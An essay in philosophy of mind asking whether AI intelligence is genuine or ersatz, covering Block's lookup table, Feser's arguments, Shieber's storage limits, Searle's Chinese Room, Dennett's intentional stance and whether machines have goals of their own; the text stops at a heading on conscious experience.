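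In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a simulation that is harder to classify. A computer starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move when light from a screen reaches your eyes. It then makes a robot type whatever your fingers would have typed. The robot discusses philosophy exactly as you would, but Block thinks the computer is only calculating the paths of particles. He sketches similar machines that simulate your neurons or your psychological mechanisms, and he admits that his case against their intelligence is incomplete.

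It is just as true that a calculator only changes voltages, yet it adds by changing them. Suppose the robot produces a good argument that nobody has thought of before. The programmers didn't work it out, and neither did you, because nobody asked you. The computer must have worked it out, however indirectly. Block suggests in a footnote that a machine of this kind can be unintelligent because the causes and effects among its states don't match those among our mental states. That may be true of some simulations, but the match seems quite close in a computer that calculates each neuron's effect on the next.

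### Five complaints

A critic who calls a system's intelligence ersatz may mean at least five things:

1. The performance breaks down when conditions change.
2. The process that produces the performance is the wrong kind.
3. The symbols mean nothing to the system, as Searle's Chinese Room is supposed to show.
4. The goals are not the system's own.
5. The system has no experience.

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is a good example of the first. It played a psychotherapist by looking for key words in what people typed. In Block's account, it ranked "father" above "everybody", so the sentence "My father is afraid of everybody" got one of its stock replies about fathers. If it found no key word, it could bring up an earlier remark that contained the word "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But it rarely fooled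 people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

Any one of these complaints can be true without the others. Block mentions someone who understands only English but has memorised replies in Chinese. The Chinese symbols mean nothing to her, but she has experiences and goals of her own. An accountant may minimise a client's tax without caring about the result. Her goal is then borrowed, but she understands what she is doing. Fixing one fault also needn't fix another. Even if ELIZA had never broken down, critics could still have objected to the way it worked.

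### When the contrast means something

To be useful, the contrast between genuine and ersatz intelligence should identify a property that the ersatz kind lacks and include some way to tell the two apart. It also shouldn't rest on origin alone.

The complaint that a machine merely follows rules often fails the first condition. Turing remarked in 1948, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that we are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Two people may therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has found out its rules, but that discovery changes only what that person knows. If neuroscientists worked out exactly how someone's brain plans a holiday, that person would not become less intelligent.

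Origin does matter for some things. In an example Dennett used in 1978, a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour is a fake, because the name belongs to wine from a particular estate, but a chemically perfect copy of vodka is still vodka. On Coelho Mollo's view, intelligence is like vodka in this respect. Origin can still be evidence about intelligence. A teacher who learns that an essay came from the internet rightly stops giving the student credit for it, because the student may not be able to write another. But the teacher cares about the student's ability, which she could test directly.

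The third condition doesn't require the difference to show up in conversation, since people could also look inside the system. Rapaport thinks internal processing matters to a judgement of intelligence only if the output fails. That seems too restrictive when the judge has seen only some of the output. A student who understands algebra and one who has memorised the answers to last year's exam may get the same mark on it. Knowing how each student got that mark helps predict how they will do on the next exam.

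In *Do As Do Does, Part Deux* (2023), the philosopher John Holbo applies this thought to forecasts about AI. If something can make small plans that succeed, and it is rapidly getting smarter, it will probably make big plans soon. He doubts the same inference works for something that only seems to make plans. A child who makes small plans tends to become an adult who makes big ones, but a painting of a precocious child doesn't turn into a painting of an adult. Holbo says he is distinguishing the two inferences, not refuting the second.

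A reader of Holbo's blog replied that a painting is an image, whereas AI systems make images, and that those images were becoming more sophisticated. The reply has held up well, since Holbo was writing about GPT-4, three years before OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof. Holbo's general point still stands, because anyone who says a system merely imitates planning ought to expect it to fail somewhere that a planner would succeed. A critic who expects no such failure must have some other difference in mind.

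### Fool's gold

The philosopher Edward Feser defends a version of the ersatz thesis that doesn't depend on failure. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) is a reply to an article in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI had reached that level. They described general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser objects that this is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also makes an argument that applies to goal-based definitions more widely:

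1. A good definition excludes things that merely resemble what it defines. "A yellowish metal" is a bad definition of gold because it doesn't exclude pyrite, or fool's gold.
2. A system that only mimics intelligence could satisfy a definition based on the tasks it can do.
3. Such a definition is therefore too broad, and nobody can use it to show that a machine is really intelligent.

Feser is right that a definition can't settle the argument by itself. Defining gold as yellow metal doesn't make all yellow metal gold. But the second premise assumes that intelligence is more than the ability to do the tasks, which defenders of the goal-based definition deny. Some things do consist in an ability. A copy of a key that opens the lock every time is a key, and it would be odd to call it a simulation of one. Feser needs a reason to think that intelligence, like gold, is more than an ability.

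The example of gold also suggests what such a reason might look like. Pyrite is brittle and leaves a dark streak on unglazed porcelain, while gold is soft and leaves a yellow one, so the hidden difference in composition has effects that a miner can see. If intelligence has a hidden nature of this kind, we would expect its absence to have effects too.

Feser adds that mathematics and language follow from intelligence but are not its essence. He compares them to the clearness of water, which follows from its chemical composition, and notes that heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is clear too. Heavy water can be used to wash a car, but an animal that drinks enough of it will die. Knowing what it can safely be used for matters much more than whether it counts as the same substance as ordinary water.

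### The magician's methods

Feser's second argument is that we already know from how AI works that it only simulates intelligence. Stage magicians use sleight of hand and other ordinary methods. Even if real magic existed, those methods could never produce it, however good the tricks became. In Feser's view, AI programs are likewise designed to produce the effects of intelligence without requiring any in the machine. They respond to the physical form of symbols rather than their meaning, so improving them only makes the illusion more convincing. He insists that this is a conceptual point, not a hypothesis that evidence might support or undermine.

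If the argument is about what the designers intended, it is weak, because what people build can differ from what they meant to build. A carpenter who makes a chair only as a stage prop may well build something that people can sit on, and many inventors designed flying machines that never left the ground. AI researchers also haven't always aimed at mimicry. ELIZA's replies were supposed to resemble a therapist's, but Deep Blue's engineers wanted it to win at chess, and it won. Language models are a mixed case, since developers train them first to predict text and then to solve problems.

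The comparison with magic also works only for some performances. A magician who makes a coin vanish hasn't destroyed it, so the apparent effect never happens. But if a performer multiplies two five-digit numbers and gets the right product, the correct answer is real. The audience might still have been deceived about who worked it out, if an assistant with a calculator was whispering through an earpiece. That would be a good reason to deny the performer credit, but it would depend on where the calculation took place, not on what the act was designed for.

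A better reading is that the methods themselves can't produce intelligence, whatever anyone intended. But a neuron also responds to the physical and chemical properties of the signals that reach it, not to their meaning. If responding to form rather than meaning rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain too. Feser can accept this consequence, because he believes that the human intellect is not wholly material. But then the argument depends on that belief, and without it the remark about methods gives the conclusion little support.

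### Feser's own definition

Feser describes the essence of intelligence as three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. Someone who forms the concepts of a triangle and an angle can judge that a triangle has three angles, and infer that a shape with four isn't a triangle. Feser is defining intelligence as a property, but a much narrower one than Pinker's ability to attain goals. A desert ant finding its way home would have no intelligence by Feser's definition.

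Feser says that mathematics and language don't always appear in intelligent beings because immaturity or brain damage can block them. A reader commented that the same things can block abstract thought, so this doesn't explain why abstract thought belongs to the essence of intelligence while mathematics and language don't. Feser can answer that an infant has the capacity for abstract thought before using it, but that makes it harder to say when a machine lacks the capacity.

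The definition is also hard to apply to computers. A program that proves theorems moves from one statement to another according to the rules of logic, and a network trained on images can sort new triangles from new squares. Whether this counts as reasoning and forming concepts depends on whether the system must also grasp what the statements and categories mean. Feser thinks that it must and that no computer does, so the definition excludes computers only if we also accept his claim about form and meaning.

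His article does mention one kind of failure, which is that programs often get "tripped up" because the link between words and meanings is imperfect. For example, a writer can express love without using the word, or use the word without expressing love. He adds that more data or better algorithms might overcome such problems, but that the result would only be a better simulation. Current language models usually handle his example.

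One of Feser's readers therefore asked whether there is anything computers will never do because it requires intelligence. Another supposed that Feser expected computers to keep failing at some tasks, in which case a machine that made revolutionary discoveries unaided would prove him wrong. A third replied that Feser's point had nothing to do with whether the simulation could be perfect. This last interpretation fits the article best. On this reading, the view predicts no failure of performance, and the only way to tell that a system is ersatz is to learn that it is a computer. It would then meet the third condition only for someone who already accepted the argument about methods.

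### Block's lookup table

Block gives a reason to think that perfect performance isn't enough for intelligence, without assuming anything about meaning or the soul. He argues against the view that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" so that the view would cover intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. The view is plausible partly because it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

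Block then describes a machine that does that. Programmers first choose a character for it to imitate, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They write one sensible reply to each remark a judge could open with, then one to everything the judge could say next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. The machine stores the replies as a branching tree. Whenever the judge types something, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, a conversation with six turns would need 1,111,110 stored replies.

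The argument goes like this:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A person can type only finitely many different things in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
3. It is therefore possible in principle to store a sensible reply for every point in every conversation, and a machine with this store would have the capacity.
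4. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
5. Intelligence is therefore not just that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls the last claim psychologism. He defends the fourth premise by saying the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He also describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he is intelligent.

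The story is less like the lookup table than it looks. The grandmasters are unknowingly playing each other, so if Jones loses to one he beats the other, and he can never score more than one point out of two. A test in new conditions, such as a game against a single opponent, would expose him, while the table would pass any test of the permitted length. The story shows that borrowed performance can mislead us about someone's ability, but not that a system could have the whole ability and lack intelligence.

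Block denies that the machine is intelligent because its processing is of the most elementary kind. His case doesn't rest on borrowing, since he says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. His argument therefore meets the second condition, because it doesn't rest on origin. It also meets the other two, because he names the fault and anyone who opened the machine could see it.

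### Could the table be intelligent after all?

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts its conclusion. He doesn't accept it, and his objection comes from a familiar way of speeding up programs by calculating answers in advance and storing them.

Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to call it intelligent. In principle, an automatic procedure could work out the program's reply at every point in every possible hour of conversation and put the replies in a table, so nobody would need to invent them. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan, so we should grant both the same mental states. He thinks people dismiss the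 table because they look at the trivial program that searches it and forget about the table itself.

This makes the fourth premise less obvious, but storing results to save time can also remove a property. If a restaurant cooked every dish on its menu in advance and froze them all, diners who ordered from the menu might notice no difference, but nobody would be cooking that evening. Similarly, the original program would work out every reply while filling the table. When the judge later asked a question, the table would only supply a stored reply. If intelligence is the ability to work things out, Block can still say that the table doesn't have it.

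McDermott is more convincing when he complains that many readers of Block drew a wider lesson, that clever programmers will always have tricks for faking intelligence and so passing Turing's test is no evidence of it. The table has to contain a reply to everything, so it isn't a collection of tricks. It even has to record how long each reply should take, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

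### How big would it be?

Block estimated the size himself. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

The observable universe contains perhaps $10^{80}$ atoms. The branching version of the machine is smaller, because it needs only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half the sentences, the last level of the tree needs about $10^{750}$ replies. This estimate is too low, because the judge may also type nonsense and the machine must have a reply to that too.

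The computer scientist Stuart Shieber approached the question from the other direction and asked how long a conversation a table could handle if it used all the storage that physics might allow. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. A store of $N$ bits, with one bit for each possible conversation, then lasts for

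$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Doubling the store adds only 0.06 seconds because of the logarithm. Shieber assumes in most of his calculations that every Planck volume, a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across, stores one bit, which is far denser than any real memory.

| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe with ten times the radius | 37.2 seconds |
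| Only the region from which a signal could arrive before the conversation ended | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds |
| The same sphere, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber says that a test lasting a few seconds is not a Turing test.

The figures depend on the pace of the conversation. Block's 100 sentences an hour are only 33 words a minute, and at that rate a table that filled the universe would cover nearly four minutes. Block also suggests restricting the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words. Even if this cut the information in each word from five bits to one, the table would cover only about 18 minutes of the full hour.

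### Block's answer

Block replies that his argument doesn't require the machine to be physically possible. A definition is supposed to hold in every case we can coherently describe, so one conceivable exception refutes it. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without building anything. Block also speculates that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit in a space the size of a head, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

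The reply works against defining thinking by conversation, but not against using conversation as evidence of thinking. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argued in 2009 that Turing never offered a definition. He needed to claim only that in the actual world, where there are no such tables, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. Similarly, a doctor can rely on a blood test even if some imaginable creature would pass it without being healthy.

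Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, had already tried to reconcile the philosophers' objection with the strong sense that a machine that passed would deserve credit. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Each right answer makes bluffing less likely but not impossible. On this view, a good conversation gives a judge statistical evidence of a general ability, and limits on storage rule out a complete table as the source of the answers. The judge still has to ask questions that the machine's makers couldn't have guessed, because a small table is enough to pass a predictable test.

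Coelho Mollo gives a similar answer, since he offers his four behavioural features only as symptoms of intelligence. Pinker's and McCarthy's definitions avoid the objection differently, because they refer to what happens inside a system, and the table does almost no computation when someone talks to it. Legg and Hutter's measure is more vulnerable to the objection, since it gives the same score to any two agents that would respond in the same way.

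### How little the argument excludes

Block's argument shows that how a system produces its behaviour can matter to whether it is intelligent, but it places only a very weak restriction on the process. Block imagines Martians who live and trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as people do, but whose psychology works quite differently. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process can't produce intelligent behaviour, and he says that a lookup table lacks the necessary "richness" of processing. He wishes he could say more about this richness, and suggests that it may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving.

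Newell and Simon's work suggests a more definite answer. They wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search", which makes planning with twenty blocks so hard for a program that tries everything. Dennett proposed to Block that intelligence is therefore the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts the explosion. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on the process behind the responses. He added that if a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our own methods may only postpone it, but if postponing it for the length of a conversation is enough, the table may qualify too.

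Shieber's figures largely remove the second half of the dilemma. A person can talk for hours with a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, whereas a lookup table the size of the universe would run out within minutes. The ability to handle a vast number of situations with limited resources is a real, measurable difference between the person and the table, though it may not be all there is to intelligence. Block would point out that the computer tracking your particles might also have this ability, at least if it could repeat the same calculation without needing ever more resources.

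The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be a complete table of conversations. If a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, used all of that memory as a table, with a single bit for each possible conversation, it could only cover conversations of up to about nine words. A model that can discuss an unfamiliar question for an hour must be constructing its replies in some other way. It could still have memorised the answers to many questions, and only experiments can show how far its success on a given test depends on that.

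## Meaning and goals of its own

A system that works out its own replies does something a lookup table can't. A critic can still object that the replies mean nothing to the system, or that it has no goals of its own.

### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, though the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they stored general information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

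Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room, carrying out by hand a program that answers questions about stories. He has three batches of Chinese writing, which are information about restaurants, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know that. He follows rules in English for identifying the symbols by shape alone and choosing which ones to hand out in response. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

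The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the formal version that John Searle published in 1984. Syntax here means the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Programs by themselves are therefore not enough for minds.

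The room is supposed to establish the third premise. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, adds that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He doesn't claim that only living tissue has such powers. He compares this to an electric engine, which must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. Engineers can measure an engine's power, but Searle doesn't say what to measure in a brain.

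This gap matters in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's story of a patient called Otto. As his neurons fail, surgeons replace them one by one with artificial ones that do the same job, and Searle operates these by remote control, following a program. Otto still talks as before. If the program adds nothing to understanding, Otto must at some point stop meaning what he says, but neither he nor his friends will report a change.

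### Who or what would understand?

The most common objection to the Chinese Room is the systems reply, according to which the man is only one part of a system that as a whole understands Chinese. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. People who give this reply deny the third premise, because they think running the right program is enough for understanding. They grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but point out that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either.

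Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

This doesn't settle the matter, because a process can go on inside a person without the person knowing about it. The philosopher Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who had memorised the program would be more like two people in one head. Cole imagines asking in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would describe someone whose history and opinions differ from Searle's, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that this other person is ignorant of it too.

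Searle had anticipated part of this objection. He replied that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. In his view, anyone who insists that the Chinese part must understand because its answers are right is assuming what they need to prove. He added that if an input, an output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

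He is right that good answers don't prove understanding. But his description of the Chinese part also assumes what he is trying to prove. The symbols are meaningless to the man, but that doesn't make them meaningless to a system that uses them to keep track of who ordered what. The stomach is a poor comparison because nobody can get answers to new questions about restaurants by studying digestion. The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. The third premise is much stronger because it implies that carrying out a program never produces understanding in anything.

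Searle also argues for the third premise without relying on what the man knows. In a passage reprinted in MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015), the man gets bored and decides to read the symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Searle says that nothing in the symbols makes one reading right.

A single slip of paper could plausibly be read as chess. A year of conversation would be much harder to read that way, because the same reading would have to make sense of every new exchange. Still, more than one reading might fit. A long conversation about an imaginary town could be just as coherent with "left" and "right" swapped throughout. To find out which word meant which, we would need some connection between the words and actual objects.

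### Cameras and arms

The robot reply provides that connection by putting the computer in a body with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Its defenders can accept all three of Searle's premises, and even his conclusion about programs by themselves, but they deny a further assumption, that a computer has only its program to give its symbols meaning.

Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know either of these things. He concludes that the extra symbols from the camera don't help him understand what any of the symbols mean.

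The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that this shows only that a link running through an uncomprehending man is the wrong kind of link. Other kinds might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Searle sat inside a giant robot, following his instructions, and the robot smashed up Tokyo, he would not be guilty of the destruction because he would not be the one doing it. This suggests that his knowledge is also a poor guide to what the robot knows.

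Whether the robot's symbols mean anything depends on what gives any symbol its meaning. On one family of theories, a state represents kiwis if it has the right causal connection to kiwis. On another, it represents them because of its links to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". Searle accepts neither. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes evidence about such links from Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who traced how one of Anthropic's models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. On the second kind of theory, connections like these give states their meaning. Searle could reply that one uninterpreted symbol has merely led to another. In 1990 he extended his argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of men who speak no Chinese and do the work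 of the neurons.

Keller and Eisenmann also report a failure that partly supports the robot reply. In a well-known test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the right answer is that she will expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, often failed to account for the change. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text stated what a transparent bag allows someone to see. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the errors to learning only from language, since models trained that way have never seen a transparent bag.

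That may be part of it, but people blind from birth can learn what sighted people see through glass. Words can evidently make up for some missing experience. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and many newer ones process images and sound as well as text.

### Does intelligence require understanding?

Searle's argument is about understanding, which Pinker's and McCarthy's definitions of intelligence don't mention. If the goal is to answer questions about a story, the room reaches it by using information about restaurants. The room is therefore intelligent to that extent under the goal-based definition, whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Searle could call this intelligence ersatz because it lacks understanding. But he stipulates that the answers are perfect, so no test of the answers could reveal that lack.

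Suppose someone slips a note under the door of Searle's Chinese room, saying in Chinese that the building is on fire. The man inside looks up the symbols, hands out a sensible reply, and stays where he is. He fails to escape because nothing connects the Chinese word for fire to leaving the building. A robot with the right sensors and program would leave. The goal-based definition therefore requires some connection between symbols and the world, at least for goals that involve more than conversation, but it doesn't require the understanding that Searle thinks the robot would still lack.

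Keller and Eisenmann summarise a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues for judging whether a machine understands something. On ability-based accounts, it does if it performs well enough, while model-based accounts also require suitable internal representations of the world. The goal-based definition requires the ability, and a good internal model is often the best way to get it. Searle requires more than either account does, because he thinks a machine could have both the ability and the representations and still understand nothing.

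### Borrowed meaning

Searle requires original intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's wish for eggs has original intentionality because it is about eggs without anyone interpreting it. Searle thinks computers are like the list, in that any meaning in their states comes from programmers and users. He says we describe thermostats as perceiving the temperature because tools are "extensions of our purposes".

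Some things don't fit easily into either category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a photograph of Turing is about Turing even if everyone who looks at it takes him for somebody else. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that one state of the world can carry information about another without an interpreter, as tree rings do about a tree's age. But he thought that genuine beliefs also need a history of natural selection or learning, and that most machines therefore have only counterfeit ones. By that standard, a machine that learned in the right way could have real beliefs, while an exact copy of you created by lightning in a swamp would have none. Dretske's distinction between genuine and counterfeit beliefs therefore depends on their origin, and it is hard to see why that would matter to someone talking to the copy.

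Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction and holds that all intentionality is derived. His 1987 argument begins with a vending machine that goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts an American quarter. If its owner ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same state now means that a customer has paid with that coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed, only what people use it for.

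Dennett then supposes that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to protect your capsule until then. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and make new plans without consulting you. However clever it becomes, its goals derive from yours. But if Richard Dawkins is right that our bodies are survival machines for our genes, we are in much the same position as the robot, and our goals are second-hand if the robot's are.

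One might object that natural selection has no purposes, so we can't have gotten ours from it. A shopping list gets its meaning from someone who already knows what eggs are, but no earlier mind gave our thoughts their meaning. Dennett can agree, because this supports his case. If a mindless process produced creatures whose thoughts are about things, then meaning doesn't always have to come from an earlier mind, and a machine's states might acquire it through training and use. Keller and Eisenmann similarly compare training to evolution, whose basic objectives are only survival and reproduction, yet gave rise to defending territory and forming social bonds. Training a network to predict the next word might also give rise to further goals. The comparison is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though it doesn't show that any particular model has such goals.

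If the shop is closed, a shopper tries the neighbours, while her shopping list does nothing. But a robot's internal states could guide its behaviour in the same way, so this difference doesn't separate people from all machines.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's own account of belief is based on prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or by assuming that it will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take what he calls the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. This is by far the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves. Few of its opponents could trace its circuits, but they can all assume that it wants to win and will notice a threat to its queen. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in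 this way has beliefs.

Dennett doesn't attribute beliefs to everything whose behaviour they would predict. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it would behave exactly as predicted, but Dennett excludes it because this description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. Thermostats are harder to exclude. McCarthy wrote that they can have beliefs, and Searle was scornful. He asks whether a thermostat's belief could be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious, and argues that if "the hunk of metal on the wall" has a mind, then a theory of mind can't explain how minds differ from livers. Dennett sees a range, with no sharp line, from systems with a few crude beliefs to systems with a great many. That seems reasonable, as long as the difference of degree is big enough to explain why we don't try to reason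 with thermostats.

Dennett resisted the conclusion that whether a stockbroker has beliefs depends on who is trying to predict him. That conclusion would follow if talk of beliefs were purely a tool for prediction, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict the stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still be missing something if they didn't notice that many different movements of his fingers or vocal cords would have placed the same order. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that such patterns exist whether or not anyone uses them.

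On this version, we can be wrong about what a system believes, because a description may work for a while without matching any lasting pattern. But Dennett thinks there is nothing more to believing than fitting such a pattern. Block's lookup table is a hard case for him, since we could predict its replies very well by assuming it had Aunt Bertha's opinions. People who think the table has no opinions must hold that beliefs depend partly on how a system works inside.

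Rapaport thinks that whether we take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". That may well be true of the model's effects on society. But if people treat a machine as wanting things that it never acts to get, they will wrongly predict what it does.

### Caring about the result

John Haugeland said in 1979 that the trouble with AI was that computers "don't give a damn". This complaint is different from Searle's, and Haugeland did not accept Searle's answer to the systems reply. He argued that if a man carried out a program that produced another mind, the man's failure to understand Chinese would be irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland thought intelligence needed "a kind of commitment in how one lives", which the encyclopedia equates with love.

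His reason was that people understand much of what others say by drawing on what matters to themselves. Someone who has felt shame will readily see why a man in a story can't face going home. But people can also understand others without sharing their concerns. A historian can explain why an eighteenth-century officer risked his life over an insult, even if she finds duelling ridiculous.

Caring may also help because an engineer who cares whether her bridge stays up will check things nobody asked her to check. If machines do worse than people because they don't care, the difference should appear in their work. But the goal-based definition would give us no reason to call a machine less intelligent if it checked just as thoroughly without caring.

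Enactivists such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson hold that minds grow out of the activity of living things, and they explain caring by self-maintenance. An organism must constantly rebuild its own parts or it ceases to exist. Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium in a way that petrol is not good for a car, because a car remains a car without doing anything. Many enactivists conclude that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own.

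This makes clear what it means for something to matter to an organism, but survival explains only some goals. A Pacific salmon dies soon after spawning, and a composer may ruin her health to finish a symphony. Some enactivists reply that habits and ways of life can maintain themselves too. That makes the theory more realistic, but a chess club also maintains itself by recruiting new members, and few people would say the club cares about chess. The theory also doesn't rule out machines with goals of their own, since engineers might build one that had to keep repairing itself to exist.

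Tooby distinguishes natural intelligence from AI by its motivation. He describes animals like us as "motivated intelligences capable of taking action", and thinks that natural intelligence evolved to control action. In 2015 he considered AI systems to be at most "trivially motivated", because their motivations had no link to a comprehensive picture of the world and they could perform only a narrow range of actions, such as running refineries. He thought engineers could design them differently, but that it would be insane to do so. He also compared AI systems to Buddhas, brilliant teachers without desires.

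Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, whose article Feser criticised, reach a similar conclusion in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026). They concede that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task. "But intelligence does not require autonomy," they write. One hypothetical case they use to work out what general intelligence involves is an oracle, which could be very wise even if it spoke only when consulted.

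Pinker's view that a system's goals have to come from outside it further weakens the complaint about borrowed goals. If a goal is a system's own only when nothing else put it there, then nobody has goals of their own. The complaint needs to be about how the system now relates to its goal.

### Serving, representing and having a stake

A system serves a goal if its behaviour tends to bring the goal about, and does so because of design, selection, training or instruction. It represents a goal if something inside it stands for the goal and guides what it does. It has a stake in a goal if the system itself is better or worse off depending on whether the goal comes about.

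| | Serves the goal | Represents the goal | Has a stake in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program: winning the game | yes | yes, in a limited way | no |
| Hired lawyer: getting her client acquitted | yes | yes | perhaps a little |
| Bacterium: finding food | yes | probably not | yes, if staying alive counts |

A chess program that looks ahead can recognise checkmate in a position that hasn't yet arisen, and choose its moves accordingly. Losing doesn't harm the program, and its representation of checkmate is limited, since it may contain nothing about what a game is or why people play.

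A defense lawyer can know what an acquittal is and plan for it without wanting it herself. Winning may help her reputation, but she could be retiring tomorrow with her fee already paid. She might even believe her client is guilty and privately hope he goes to prison. If she still argues the case brilliantly, her not wanting to win is no reason to doubt her intelligence.

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so and then tumbles to face a new direction. It compares the concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when conditions are improving. This takes it towards food, but Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. It seems to respond to whatever fits its receptors, so there is little reason to think that anything inside it represents food,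 even though it will die if it finds none.

The goal-based definition requires a system to serve a goal by using information and getting round obstacles. The bacterium barely qualifies, because it has one simple method and can do little else when that fails. The definition doesn't explicitly require a system to represent its goal, but a planner has to, because it can't choose actions because they lead to an outcome unless it can recognise that outcome in advance. No version of the definition requires the system to have a stake in the outcome. Critics are right that chess programs have nothing at stake, but the lawyer's case suggests that this is a lack of motivation, not of intelligence.

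### Conscious experience

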